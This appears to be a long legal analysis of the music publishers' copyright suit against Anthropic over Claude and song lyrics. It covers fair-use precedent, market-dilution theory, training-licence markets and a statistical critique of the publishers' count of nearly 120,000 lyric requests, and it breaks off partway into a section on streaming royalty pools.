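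Meta had the burden of proof and offered some evidence. Its expert found that the release of Llama 3 had no discernible short-term effect on sales of the authors' books or other books in the training data. Judge Chhabria recognised that this did not rule out later harm. But when a defendant produces evidence of no harm and the plaintiff has no data to rebut it, the defendant wins the factor.

The authors suing Meta asked Judge Chhabria to infer the harm, as an appeals court in New York had done in *Hachette v. Internet Archive* (2024). The Internet Archive had let people download identical copies of publishers' books for free, so the court could easily infer that some would do so instead of paying. The authors' theory against Meta required many more assumptions. Llama would have to be capable of writing competing books, and people would have to use it for that. Readers would have to buy those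 books in place of human-written ones, and in place of these authors' books in particular. Llama would also have to be meaningfully better at writing them because of its training on copyrighted material. Chhabria thought much of this likely and said that his conclusion might be "in significant tension with reality", but he would not assume it all without evidence.

Because Meta had such a strong case on the first factor, the authors needed to win decisively on the fourth. But Judge Chhabria said they could have prevented summary judgment for Meta, and reached a jury, with any evidence of dilution that a jury could have used to find for them.

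His views on dilution did not change the result, so Goodwin's *Northern District of California Judge Rules That Meta's Training of AI Models* (2025) classes them as dicta, meaning remarks that do not bind later courts. A trial judge's ruling would not bind Judge Lee in any case. She sits in the same federal district as both men and can agree with either or neither.

### The case for and against

The simplest argument for considering dilution comes from the wording of the statute, which tells courts to consider the "effect of the use" on a work's market or value. The use is the copying done for training. That phrase does not require the effect to come through a second act of infringement. If songwriters earn less because a company copied their songs into a model, their loss is, on an ordinary reading, an effect of the copying.

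But courts have never counted every effect, and *Campbell* excludes the sales a song loses to parody. Judges therefore need a principle for deciding which effects count, and opponents of market dilution base theirs on the rights that copyright gives. They argue that an owner controls copies and derivative works but not other people's new songs, so a loss counts only when a copy or adaptation replaces a sale or licence. Matthew Sag made a similar argument in the *Fordham Law Review* in 2024, when he distinguished direct from indirect substitution and said that outputs should count only if they infringe. *Campbell* does not settle the matter, because the rap song in that case borrowed from Roy Orbison's and the Supreme Court had no reason to consider a rival that borrowed nothing.

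Opponents also rely on the rule that anyone may use a style or genre, which both judges accepted. If a company's liability grows with the number of love songs its model writes, the owners of old love songs seem to gain some control over the whole genre. *Market Dilution or Market Delusion* (2026), published in December by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, states the objection in its subtitle, "Competition Is Not Infringement".

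But under the dilution theory, a copyright owner can object only to the copying of its own works. It has no claim against someone who writes a new love song, or against a developer that trained its model on licensed or out-of-copyright lyrics, even if that model floods the genre with new songs. Similarly, cheap recording software has let far more people release music, but songwriters cannot sue its makers for the extra competition, because the makers did not copy songs to build it. Judge Chhabria added that a developer who loses on fair use can usually go on training if it pays for licences.

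The reply, however, depends entirely on whether the copied lyrics made the model better at writing songs. If they did, it is reasonable to hold the developer responsible for some of the extra competition. If the model would have written much the same songs without them, the songwriters have lost money to a new technology, and copyright has never protected them against that. The theory therefore requires a comparison with a model trained without the copied works, and the plaintiffs in *Kadrey* had no evidence for that comparison.

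The two sides also disagree about copyright's purpose. Judge Chhabria stressed the incentive to create, but he also quoted the Supreme Court's statement that the goal is "broad public availability of literature, music, and the other arts". A machine that writes songs on request makes more songs available, at least at first, but the public may be worse off later if professional songwriters give up. Judge Chhabria treated the new works people make with Llama as a possible harm to authors, yet he also counted Llama's help in creating new expression as a public benefit, which slightly favoured Meta. Neither he nor Judge Alsup had evidence about whether authors were writing less.

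The deepest disagreement is over what a model takes from the works it learns from. Judge Alsup thought it took style and technique, which nobody owns, while Judge Chhabria thought it benefited from the authors' actual expression, which copyright protects. Both descriptions are partly true, since training uses the precise words of each lyric but leaves mostly a blend of patterns from many texts in the model. *Sega* does not clearly settle which description should control, because Accolade studied Sega's code to learn how a console worked, not to write better code.

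### What courts have said since

The Ross case gave an appeals court its first chance to rule on AI training. Before the June 2026 argument, Jahner (2026) wrote in *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* that the judges' treatment of market impact could affect the cases against Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. Writers' groups tried to raise dilution before the court. In a brief supporting Thomson Reuters, the AI Coalition for Data Integrity called dilution a recognised copyright harm and criticised both *Kadrey* and *Bartz*.

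On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit, which hears appeals from Delaware, upheld the ruling against Ross. Writing for the court, Montgomery-Reeves called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". She based the holding on Ross's ambition to compete directly with Westlaw by using the headnotes for a highly similar purpose, a ground that does not depend on market dilution. She also pointed out that Ross's AI was not generative. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reported that copyright lawyers still expected the parties in other AI cases to start testing the reach of her reasoning almost immediately.

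In *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (2026), the consultant Markus Brinsa thought the court cared less about the training step than about the model's purpose. That reading could help either side in the lyrics case. The publishers can argue that Claude writes lyrics, as their songwriters do. Anthropic can argue that Ross built its system only to do Westlaw's job, while Claude does thousands of different jobs.

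In April 2026, the same appeals court had held that UpCodes, which runs a searchable database of building codes, was probably making fair use of the technical standards it republished. Lawmakers had written those standards into the codes. Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* attributes the outcome to the failure of the standards' owner, ASTM, to prove that UpCodes had usurped its market. UpCodes had copied the standards word for word, so if ASTM needed evidence of market harm, a plaintiff would presumably need it too when the competing works copy nothing.

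None of this settled the question for generative models. On 30 September 2026 Law360's *IP Notebook* still described dilution as an "unsettled" theory. In October the Copyright Alliance (2026) filed a brief in New York urging Judge Sidney Stein, who is hearing the combined copyright cases against OpenAI, not to follow *Kadrey* or *Bartz*. Judge Chhabria was sympathetic to authors in *Kadrey*, but the Alliance's objections to the ruling are understandable because Meta won and he refused to count lost training licences. Neither the Third Circuit's rulings nor Judge Stein's bind Judge Lee.

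### What a plaintiff would need to prove

A plaintiff in Judge Alsup's court could not win on dilution with any amount of evidence. Before a judge who accepts the theory, *Kadrey* is the best guide to what the evidence should contain. The defendant formally has to prove fair use, but the thirteen authors lost despite that, so a careful plaintiff would set out to prove that:

- the defendant's own model can write works of the relevant kind, and people use it to do so;
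- those works compete in a market where the plaintiff sells or licenses the works that the defendant copied;
- customers choose them over the plaintiff's works, or are less likely to find the plaintiff's works because of them;
- the loss is substantial, or would be if other developers trained their models in the same way;
- the loss is greater than it would be if developers had trained their models without the copied works.

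Sales figures can help with most of these, but not the last, because there is usually no model trained without the copied works to compare against. A plaintiff could ask an expert to train two smaller models, one with lyrics and one without, and have listeners or music buyers compare the songs they write. The defendant's own files may be a cheaper source of evidence. In *Kadrey*, Meta employees described books as the "best resources we can think of" for training and said it was "really important" to get them quickly. A developer that wrote about song lyrics in those terms would struggle to argue later that the lyrics made no difference.

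## March 2026: the publishers' three routes to market harm

The publishers set out their evidence on 23 March 2026, when they asked Judge Lee for summary judgment. The motion came with a 47-page statement of 218 facts that they consider undisputed, according to Music Business Worldwide's *UMG, Concord, and ABKCO file new motion* (2026). PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026) notes that the publishers blacked out parts of the first public copy and filed a fuller one on 22 September.

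Under the fourth factor, Concord Music Group and the other publishers claim three kinds of harm: Claude's copies and reworkings replace licensed lyrics, its new lyrics dilute the market for human-written songs, and Anthropic's unpaid use of lyrics undermines the sale of training licences. Only the first claim depends on Claude giving out the publishers' words, so the other two would survive even if guardrails blocked every existing lyric. The publishers call the harms independent, so they could lose on one and still rely on the others.

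### The test of the 499 songs

To argue that Claude replaces a lyric site, the publishers first had to show that it could supply the lyrics. According to the publishers, when their investigators asked for the lyrics of each work in the lawsuit, Claude gave an exact or close copy every time and often named the song. It also reproduced lyrics in response to dozens of prompts that asked for them only indirectly or asked for a reworking.

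The publishers argue that Claude's answers are "strikingly similar" to their lyrics, citing their own side-by-side comparison and one by their linguist, Robert Leonard. The legal term means a match so close that nobody could plausibly have written the second text without copying the first. Such matches help the publishers prove which lyrics were in the training data. Anthropic had admitted training at least one Claude model on a dataset with the lyrics to at least 100 of the works, and a word-for-word answer is good evidence that the lyrics to one of the other works were in the training data too.

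Anthropic objects that the publishers' own agents prompted many of these answers. The publishers cite decisions in which a copy supplied to a plaintiff's investigator still counted as infringement. Those decisions support the infringement claim but do little to show market harm, because an investigator would not otherwise have visited a lyric site. The test shows what Claude could do when the investigators ran it, but it doesn't measure how often anyone else used Claude to get lyrics. The publishers also chose which songs to sue over, so the perfect score is weak evidence of how Claude would handle an obscure song from their catalogues of millions of compositions.

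### Copies, reworkings and the licences they replace

The publishers license lyrics to the aggregators LyricFind and Musixmatch, which sublicense them to Google, Lyrics.com and others. The publishers also license lyrics to the website Genius, to music services such as Spotify and Apple Music, and to social media platforms such as Facebook and YouTube. People use these services to look up the words of a song, to identify a song from a line they remember, or to find a translation.

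The publishers say that Claude has done all of these things without a licence. They quote the Supreme Court's statement in *Campbell* that commercial duplication that replaces the original in the market is likely to cause legally recognised harm.

The publishers had made much the same argument in 2023, but now they had records of real users. Music Business Worldwide reports that, according to the publishers, those records show Claude reproducing lyrics for people who asked for translations, chords, homework help, website articles or simply the lyrics themselves. The publishers also point to a fine-tuning dataset that Anthropic released. They say it contains requests for lyrics to songs in the lawsuit, and that Anthropic's reviewers chose answers with accurate lyrics over answers with mistakes. If so, it is harder for Anthropic to call the copies a "bug", since its own reviewers preferred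 accurate recitation.

The publishers offer less evidence of financial loss. In this part of the motion they say that Claude denies them their customary fees and threatens income from existing licensees, but they name no licensee that cancelled or paid less. Judge Lee criticised the same gap in 2025. It matters less now because, under *McGucken*, the publishers need only show that the practice would hurt the market if it became widespread, and free lyrics from every chatbot plausibly would.

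Market harm is harder to show if the practice is running a chatbot with guardrails. The publishers reply that the guardrails have failed, and cite lyrics from "American Girl", "Dog Days Are Over" and "White Christmas" that Claude gave out after they sued. These examples show that Anthropic had not solved the problem, but to show that Claude was still replacing lyric sites, the publishers would need to know how often the guardrails failed.

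For reworkings, the publishers rely on other licences, which they already grant for samples, remixes, sheet music, karaoke products, greeting cards, merchandise and interpolations, in which a musician performs part of an older song within a new one. They say that Claude combines their lyrics with other text in many of the same ways. *McGucken* supports this argument too, because the Ninth Circuit said that an infringing use would destroy a derivative market when the use is of the same type as works made by licensed users.

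How much the publishers lose depends on who asks for the reworking. A greeting-card company that prints an altered chorus from Claude avoids a fee that its competitors pay. Someone who asks for a mash-up of two songs to amuse a friend would almost certainly not have bought a remix licence. The publishers' list of licensed products shows that the market exists, but not which kind of user Claude was serving.

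### The jingle and the playlist

The publishers need a longer argument for new lyrics, because the output doesn't reproduce a particular song. They rely on the theory of market dilution that Judge Chhabria set out in *Kadrey* and the Copyright Office endorsed, and they say the harm is already happening. Complete Music Update's *Claude's AI lyrics cause market dilution say music publishers* quotes their statement that people are using Claude to produce lyrics "in huge numbers" and that songs made with "tools like Claude" are saturating streaming platforms. That statement doesn't specify how many of those songs have any connection to Anthropic.

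The publishers' two most concrete examples appear in the discussion of the first factor, where they argue that Claude's lyrics serve the same purpose as their own. In one, an advertiser gets jingle lyrics from Claude instead of paying a commercial songwriter whose lyrics Anthropic used in training. The publishers say only that an advertiser "could" do this. For support, they cite an item in their statement of facts that they also cite as evidence that Claude reproduces existing lyrics, which is a different kind of output.

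If an advertiser did this, whether the loss counts would depend on what the advertiser would otherwise have bought. If it would have licensed an existing song, that song's publisher has lost a fee for a work that Anthropic may have copied. If it would have hired someone to write a new jingle, the songwriter has lost a commission, but Anthropic cannot have copied a jingle that was never written. The fourth factor concerns the market for the copied work, so the publishers would have to argue that commissions and existing songs belong to one market. That is plausible for an advertiser choosing between the two, but the publishers' example describes a lost commission.

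The other example is an algorithmic Spotify playlist. The publishers say that when the algorithm picks a song with AI-written lyrics over one with human-written lyrics, the AI lyrics "directly substitute" for the human ones. This example fits the fourth factor better because the song left out already exists and would have earned royalties. A playlist also has limited room, so including one song more clearly displaces another.

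The playlist example needs more steps, though. Someone has to ask Claude for lyrics, set them to music, record the song and release it, and the algorithm has to select it over a song that the publishers control. The lyrics are also only part of the song. If the musician would have released the same track with lyrics from another chatbot or their own, Claude has cost the publishers nothing. In the fourth-factor section, the publishers say that new lyrics "indirectly" substitute for their works, which describes the playlist example better.

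The publishers add that AI songs will "crowd out" new songwriters, and quote interviews that Anthropic conducted using Claude. In those interviews, creative professionals who use Claude worried about AI tools that "infinitely generate new music" and about saturated streaming platforms. These fears are awkward for Anthropic because its own research recorded them, but they are predictions by people who had not measured the harm.

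The publishers also argue that copyright exists to encourage people to write, that Claude needs no such encouragement, and that its output, which nobody can own, removes songwriters' reason to work. A federal appeals court in Washington held in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) that copyright requires a human author. The argument is a fair reply to Judge Alsup's comparison with schoolchildren, who grow up to be authors with copyrights of their own. The lack of copyright is also a disadvantage of Claude's lyrics, because an advertiser that wants a jingle nobody else can use has some reason to pay a person to write it.

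### Whether the lyrics made a difference

The dilution argument also requires that training on lyrics made Claude better at writing them. On this point, the publishers quote testimony that may hurt them as much as it helps. Music Business Worldwide reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, swore that the company had no particular interest in these publishers' songs and that it treats works of a similar type as "fungible", or interchangeable, when training a model. The publishers use this against Anthropic's fair-use defence, arguing that if Anthropic doesn't need their lyrics, it can stop using them.

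But Kaplan's statement also suggests that Claude would write much the same songs without the publishers' lyrics, which would break the causal link between the copying and the competition. The effect on the publishers' case depends largely on what Kaplan meant by works of a similar type. If lyrics are interchangeable only with other lyrics, the publishers can still use the broader comparison from *Kadrey*, with a Claude trained on no unlicensed lyrics at all. Even that argument fails if ordinary prose can replace lyrics in training.

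The publishers take a narrower view when they discuss the purpose of the copying. They say that Judge Lee should consider only what Anthropic did with their lyrics, and not Claude's ability to write computer code or interpret medical images, because no evidence links the lyrics to those abilities. This is a strong point against a defence that relies on everything Claude can do. Anthropic could reply that the publishers should also have to link their lyrics to the new songs. The publishers could reasonably answer that Claude is more likely to learn songwriting than coding from songs, though this is an inference rather than a measurement.

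### The market for training licences

The publishers' claim about training licences is that Anthropic took for free something that other AI companies pay for, and it doesn't depend on anything Claude writes. The publishers have licensed works for training to several companies, including the AI music companies Udio and Klay Vision, and say they are exploring many more deals. They cite the Ninth Circuit's decision in *VHT v. Zillow* (2019), a dispute over property photographs, in which licences for a "handful" of works were enough to show that a market was more than hypothetical.

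Two groups of trade associations filed supporting briefs a week later. RIAA's *Amicus Brief in Support of Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026) has the longer list of music deals. It comes from the Recording Industry Association of America and seven other music organisations, some of whose members are plaintiffs in the case. Universal and Warner have agreements with Udio and with Stability AI. Klay has deals with all three major music companies for a platform trained entirely on licensed music, and the publisher Kobalt has licensed songs to ElevenLabs. Musixmatch has signed AI licensing deals for lyrics with the publishing arms of Sony, Universal and Warner.

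The other brief, the Association of American Publishers' *Brief of Amici Curiae AAP, N/MA, STM, and Authors Guild* (2026), concerns books, journals and news. Its chart of AI licences for text lists OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta among the buyers. The chart combines licences for training with licences for looking up current articles to answer users' questions, so it overstates the evidence for a training market by an unknown amount.

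The briefs show that music companies sell training licences to makers of AI music, and that developers of general-purpose models buy text. They give no example of a general-purpose developer buying song lyrics for training, which is the deal the publishers say Anthropic should have made. The Musixmatch agreements come closest because they cover lyrics, but Musixmatch is a lyrics company, not a rival of Anthropic. The fourth factor covers potential markets, though, and these examples make such a deal much easier to imagine than it was in 2023.

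Anthropic has argued since 2023 that a model needs text from too many owners to license it all. It told the Copyright Office that year that a rule always requiring licences would "effectively lock up access to the vast majority of works". RIAA and the other music groups reply that streaming services have licensed tens of millions of recordings, and that even if some works are hard to license, that is no reason to take all of them for free. Their reply is persuasive for lyrics, since a few large publishers control a great many songs and already license them in bulk, but it is a weaker answer to Anthropic's point about the rest of the web.

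### The circularity objection

Even a busy market for training licenses may not help the publishers, because counting an unpaid training fee as harm assumes that the use was unfair, which is what the court must decide. This circularity troubled Judge Chhabria in *Kadrey*.

Judge Chhabria was quoting *Tresóna Multimedia v. Burbank High School Vocal Music Association* (2020), a Ninth Circuit decision about student choral arrangements that used parts of existing songs. The appeals court said that a copyright owner loses a potential market in every fair-use case if courts define that market as licences for the disputed use.

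The publishers' supporters rely mainly on decisions from the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York. In *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), scientists at the oil company had photocopied journal articles without paying. Publishers had only recently begun to license photocopying, but the court counted the lost fees as market harm, though it warned against finding harm automatically whenever a user has not paid. In *Ringgold v. Black Entertainment Television* (1997), the court said judges could avoid this circular reasoning by considering only "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed markets". In 2018, it ruled against TVEyes, partly because the company's service for searching and watching television clips deprived Fox News of licensing revenue.

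The music groups argue that *Tresóna* concerned a nonprofit educational use for which no licensing market existed, whereas AI companies do buy training licences. The Association of American Publishers and its co-signers add that it would be "equally circular" to ignore a market because it is new. The word "potential" in the statute would mean very little if AI companies could defeat every emerging market by refusing to pay before it matured.

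These replies address only one of the objection's two versions. Anthropic (2025) made both, under separate headings, in its summary-judgment motion in *Bartz*. It argued that no viable market existed for licensing the authors' works to train language models, and that, as a matter of law, a transformative use causes no market harm that counts. Evidence of real deals rebuts the first argument but not the second, because a company may buy a licence to avoid a lawsuit, get cleaner files or keep a supplier friendly, even if the law would have let it copy for free. 2 Live Crew offered to pay for the song it parodied, and the Supreme Court did not hold the offer against the group.

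To overcome the legal argument, the publishers have to show that training is not transformative, or that it produces substitutes for their songs. The second option follows *Authors Guild v. HathiTrust* (2014), a case about a searchable database of scanned books, in which the Second Circuit said that lost licence fees count if the use substitutes for the original. The publishers accept that test and say that Anthropic meets it because Claude generates competing lyrics. But this makes their claim about training licences depend on their claims about copies or dilution more than they suggest. A judge who thinks that new lyrics are lawful competition, and that guardrails have dealt with the copies, may find no substitution that would make the lost training fee count.

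### Getting past *Bartz* and *Kadrey*

The publishers' main answer to both rulings is that they have evidence of copied output and the authors did not. They quote Judge Alsup's remark that such output would make it "a different case" and Judge Chhabria's remark that market harm would be easier to find if a model could regurgitate the books. The publishers' test covered 499 songs, and they also have Anthropic's records of real users, so their position on this point is much stronger than the authors' was.

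They also say that both judges misapplied *Warhol* by asking what training does with text in general rather than why the developer used the plaintiffs' works. They say that Judge Alsup did not consider Anthropic's commercial motive when he assessed training, and that Judge Chhabria mentioned Meta's but gave it no weight. They prefer Judge Bibas's approach in *Ross*. The comparison with *Ross* is strongest for recited lyrics, since a Claude that recites songs serves the same purpose as a lyric site, much as Ross's search engine served the same purpose as Westlaw.

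The publishers cannot use copied output to distinguish *Bartz* on competition from new lyrics, because Judge Alsup held that no amount of lawful competition counts as market harm. On that issue they need Judge Lee to reject his reasoning and follow Judge Chhabria's, then find that they have the evidence the plaintiffs in Judge Chhabria's case lacked. On training licences they need her to disagree with both judges, who refused to count the lost fees. The Association of American Publishers argues that the licensing market was less developed when the authors brought their cases, which would let her disagree without saying that the judges were wrong at the time. But neither judge relied only on the lack of a market, and Judge Chhabria's objection was that authors had no right to the fee, however many companies were willing to pay it.

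## The count of nearly 120,000 requests for new lyrics

At the October hearing, the music publishers' lawyer, Matt Oppenheim, cited nearly 120,000 requests to Claude for synthetic lyrics in six months. By contrast, the authors who sued Meta could not show that the AI-written books on Amazon came from Llama, or even that people used Llama to write books.

The figure comes from EconoTimes, which cites Reuters for part of its account of the hearing and paraphrases Oppenheim instead of quoting him. The article does not give the dates of the six months or name the person who counted the requests. It also does not explain how that person decided what qualified as a request for lyrics, or whether the search covered all of Claude's records or only some.

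A lawyer's statement in argument is not evidence, so the number matters at summary judgment only if something in the court record supports it, such as an expert's report, a set of user records or an Anthropic employee's testimony. Anyone tracing it would start with the publishers' list of facts they consider undisputed, Concord Music Group's *Plaintiffs' Moving Separate Statement in Support of Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026), and the fuller versions of the briefs that both sides filed publicly in September.

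### What the publishers mean by "synthetic"

The word "synthetic" describes the lyrics that people asked for, not the requests. In their March motion, Concord Music Group and the other publishers object to Claude repeating their lyrics, producing derivatives of them, and writing "synthetic lyrics that compete with Publishers". That sentence treats synthetic lyrics as separate from copies and derivatives.

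The motion is less clear in a heading that puts "new" in quotation marks and describes the lyrics as "based on the Works", which could equally mean reworkings. If whoever counted the requests read "new" that way, the 120,000 may include requests for mash-ups, parodies and extra verses to existing songs. Those requests belong to a different legal argument, because the publishers say that reworkings infringe copyright and replace licences they already sell.

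A count of requests also doesn't show whether Claude answered with new lyrics or existing ones, and the answer is what matters legally. One request for a new song, for example, produced lyrics from "American Pie."

Some of the requests could have come from the publishers' own investigators, who tested Claude extensively. In December 2025, Anthropic asked a judge to make the publishers hand over the prompts and outputs from those tests. According to Atkins (2025), in *Anthropic Seeks Music Publishers' Claude IP Testing Data*, the publishers called this an overbroad third attempt to get around work-product protection, which shields material prepared for a lawsuit. If Claude's records include the tests, a careful count should exclude them. The effect is probably small, because one request for each of the 499 songs would be 0.4% of 120,000, and those requests were for existing lyrics, not new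 ones. It would be larger if the investigators had also asked for many new songs.

### A sample or a total

Nearly 120,000 requests over 182 days is about 660 a day. Whether that is a lot depends on how many of Claude's records the search covered.

Anthropic holds those records, and the publishers can see only what it hands over. The magistrate judge's 2025 order gave the publishers a sample. Sampling is a common compromise in such disputes because a chatbot's full records are enormous and include many private conversations unrelated to the lawsuit. Since the publishers had access to a sample, Oppenheim's count more likely covers that sample than all of Claude's users. But Anthropic could have searched all its records itself and given the publishers the result.

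If the count comes from a random sample, dividing 120,000 by the fraction of all records that were sampled gives an estimate of the total.

| Share of records searched | Estimated requests in six months | Estimated requests per day |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 120,000 | 660 |
| 10% | 1.2 million | 6,600 |
| 1% | 12 million | 66,000 |
| 0.1% | 120 million | 660,000 |

These rows imply very different volumes of requests. The publishers' motion cites an estimate by the streaming service Deezer that it receives more than 60,000 AI-made tracks a day, according to Music Business Worldwide. If Claude received only 660 requests a day, and every one became a released song, those songs would equal roughly 1% of that number. If the 660 came from a 1% sample, Claude received about 66,000 requests a day, which is above Deezer's 60,000 figure.

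The low end of the table looks a little too low. If a million people used Claude on an average day, 660 requests would be about one for every 1,500 users, and asking for a song is one of the more obvious things to try with a chatbot. This is another reason, though a weak one, to suspect that the count comes from a sample, since both the number of users and the dates are guesses.

There is also reason to doubt that the count comes from a random sample. Oppenheim wanted the judge to see a large threat, and 12 million requests would have been more persuasive than 120,000. He may have used the smaller number because the fraction might be confidential, since it would help competitors work out how much people use Claude. Or Anthropic might have selected the records by searching for words such as "lyrics" and "song". Records chosen that way contain far more requests for songs than the rest, so nobody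 could properly multiply the result. The count would then be a minimum, assuming that whoever counted the requests classified them correctly.

The dates also matter. If the count comes from the sample that the court ordered in 2025, the six months probably ended by the middle of that year. The count would then cover older versions of Claude and could greatly understate how many people ask for lyrics now. A count from 2026 would be better evidence of current demand but would leave less room to argue that requests have since increased.

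Knowing the total number of exchanges in the same period would also help establish whether lyrics are a common or rare use of Claude, which affects two of the fair-use factors differently. Anthropic says it collected lyrics only as a byproduct of gathering essentially all the text on the public web, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic replies that it needed essentially all public web text* (2026). If lyrics are a tiny share of requests, that helps Anthropic argue under the first factor that Claude has a much broader purpose. It helps less under the fourth factor, market harm, where the absolute number of requests matters more than the share, because songwriters lose the same amount of work whether lyrics are 5% of Claude's use or 0.05%.

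### Why sorting errors matter more than sampling error

If the nearly 120,000 requests came from a random sample, the sampling error would be small. When a random sample contains *k* examples of something fairly rare, the standard error of the count is about the square root of *k*. The square root of 120,000 is about 346, so the 95% margin of error is about 680 requests either way, or 0.6%. A 1% sample would give an estimated total of 12 million, with a margin of error of about 68,000.

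The margin would be wider if the sample consisted of whole conversations, because requests for lyrics come in clusters. If every conversation about a song contained five requests, the 120,000 requests would come from 24,000 conversations, and the margin would roughly double to 1.3%, which is still small.

Errors in sorting the records could be far larger. If the sample contained five million exchanges, each a user's message and Claude's answer, 120,000 requests would be 2.4% of it. Five million exchanges are too many for people to read, so software has to find the requests, either by searching for keywords or by having a language model label each exchange. Some labels will be wrong, because a user can mention lyrics without requesting a new song. For example, a person might paste in their own lyrics to have the spelling checked, ask what a line in a song means, or want help building a lyrics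 website.

Suppose also that the software finds 90% of the real requests and wrongly flags 1% of everything else. Even at that low rate, it would wrongly flag about 49,000 of the nearly five million other exchanges. Only about 71,000 of the 120,000 flagged exchanges would be real requests. Including the ones it missed, the true number in the sample would be about 79,000.

The general formula is

*T* = (*C* − *bN*) / (*s* − *b*)

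where *T* is the true number of requests, *C* is the number flagged, *N* is the number of exchanges searched, *s* is the share of real requests that the software finds, and *b* is the share of other exchanges that it flags by mistake. With the other assumptions unchanged, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% gives a true number of about 128,000, and a rate of 2% gives about 23,000. So a change of less than two percentage points in the false-alarm rate cuts the answer by more than four-fifths, while the sampling error is well under 1%.

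The problem gets worse as the search gets larger. In a search of 50 million exchanges, a false-alarm rate of 0.24% could produce all 120,000 flags even if nobody had asked for a song. If the records are a random sample, scaling up the count multiplies the mistakes along with the real requests.

This is fairly easy to check. Someone could read 1,000 randomly chosen flagged exchanges. If 590 were real requests for new lyrics, the real share would be 59%, give or take about three percentage points, and the publishers could say with some confidence that about 71,000 of the 120,000 were genuine. Finding the requests that the software missed is harder. In the example with a 1% false-alarm rate, a person reading 1,000 unflagged exchanges would expect to find only one or two. But missed requests make the publishers' count too low, so they would do little harm to the publishers' case.

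But better software cannot fix a vague definition of a request. Someone might ask for a wedding song and then send three more messages asking for changes. If the rule was to count messages, 120,000 requests at that rate would mean 30,000 songs. If the rule was to count conversations, there could be more than 120,000 songs, because someone might ask for ten versions of a jingle in one conversation. The person counting also had to decide how to treat poems, rap verses, nursery rhymes and football chants. Most of these choices are defensible, but Judge Lee would need to know which ones the person made.

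### From a request to a lost fee

Even a perfect count would measure only requests, not how many lyrics Claude wrote or what users did with them. Claude probably answered most of the requests, because the guardrails target existing lyrics. Some may still have failed, for instance because a user named a famous songwriter or quoted a few lines as a model. Many people also ask a chatbot for a song for fun, such as one about their cat, and do nothing with it after reading it.

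After that, the harm could take either form in the publishers' examples, a lost jingle fee or lost playlist streams. A songwriter can lose a jingle fee even if nobody releases the jingle on Spotify. Lost streams require a released song, but they depend on what listeners play, not on whether the song's maker would have hired a songwriter.

The number of requests is not enough to estimate lost sales, as some invented figures show. If Claude answered 95% of the 120,000 requests, and people made three requests for each song, the result was 38,000 songs. If 1% of them replaced a paid commission or a licence, songwriters and publishers lost 380 sales in six months. If people released 5% of them, 1,900 new tracks reached streaming services. If the count comes from a 1% random sample, these numbers rise to 38,000 lost sales and 190,000 tracks. But if only one song in 10,000 replaced paid work, the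 lost sales fall back to 380. The share of users who would otherwise have paid therefore matters as much as the size of the sample, and counting requests cannot measure it.

The records could reveal some of this, because people often tell a chatbot what they want a song for. A message might mention a bakery's radio advertisement, a child's birthday or an album due out in March. An expert could read a few thousand requests and estimate how many were commercial. A finding that 6,000 of the requests came from businesses that needed music for advertisements would be much better evidence for the publishers than the total of nearly 120,000, because such businesses normally pay for lyrics.

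The harm also depends on the type of customer. Developers can connect their own programs to Claude, and a single songwriting app could send 660 requests a day. If the records include such apps, the count may reflect a few businesses that sell lyrics or songs in direct competition with songwriters. If the records come only from people chatting with Claude, hobbyists probably make up more of the total. Requests from those businesses could do more damage than a larger number from hobbyists.

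Some users may be songwriters, and it would be strange to treat requests that help them write songs as lost business. Anthropic's interviews found creative professionals who use Claude. A songwriter stuck on a song's bridge might ask for twenty possible lines, reject nineteen and rewrite the other. That exchange could add twenty requests to the count and help produce a song that one of the publishers later licenses.

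The number of requests also cannot show that training on the publishers' songs improved Claude's lyrics, because people ask for lyrics before they see how good they are. A Claude trained without any song lyrics might have received many of the same requests and answered them less well. Repeat requests would tell the publishers more, because if users came back for more songs after seeing the first one, its quality was presumably part of the reason.

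### What the publishers can fairly take from the number

The count still helps the publishers with the first step in showing market dilution, which is that people use the model to make works of the relevant kind. Judge Lee does not have to speculate about that step, as Judge Chhabria did in *Kadrey*, if Oppenheim's number is even roughly right. People regularly ask Claude for lyrics, which are what the publishers sell. This is a closer match than in *Kadrey*, where a reader looking for Sarah Silverman's memoir was unlikely to accept a machine-written romance instead.

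A songwriter who finished one lyric every working day would need about 460 years to write 120,000. Many of the requests are probably for revisions or jokes, but even a tenth of them would be 46 years' work for the songwriter, and Claude could do it in six months. The publishers complain in their motion that Claude can write lyrics "in seconds, on a vast scale", and the count is evidence that people use this ability.

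The publishers' best legal argument is that Claude is only one chatbot. According to PayAuthors, they said in their August brief that market harm need only be likely if the use became widespread. Under that test, a modest number of requests to Claude could represent a much larger number across the industry. If Claude handled 5% of all chatbot use and people asked other chatbots for songs at the same rate, 120,000 requests to Claude would mean 2.4 million across all chatbots. This answers the objection that 660 requests a day is too few to matter, but it doesn't make any one request more likely to replace paid work.

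Anthropic is also better placed than the publishers to explain the number. It has the full records, knows how many exchanges took place, and could have an expert examine what people wanted the songs for. Since Anthropic has to prove fair use, the publishers can argue that it should not benefit from leaving those questions unanswered. Meta benefited from similar gaps in *Kadrey*, but it had offered a study of book sales, and the authors had no data of their own. If Anthropic's main response is that the publishers have identified no specific harm, a properly documented count would weaken that response.

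The count alone would not be enough for the publishers to win the fourth fair use factor on new lyrics. Judge Lee would still have to infer that some of the requests replaced paid songwriting or took streams from existing songs, and that training on lyrics was partly responsible. A jury might draw the first inference from common sense, since at least a few of the nearly 120,000 requests must have had a commercial purpose. The publishers would need evidence about what people did with the songs to show how many requests had such a purpose and whether they cost these publishers anything noticeable.

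## From new lyrics to lost royalties: the evidence from streaming

Someone who gets a lyric from Claude can set it to music and release the song on Spotify. In their March motion, Concord Music Group and the other publishers argue that songs like this cost them money, partly because of how streaming services divide royalties. They say a publisher can lose income even if people play its songs as often as before.

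### How a royalty pool works

Spotify, Apple Music and several other services divide their royalty pools in proportion to streams, according to Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026). As a formula:

payment = pool × (rightsholder's streams ÷ all streams)

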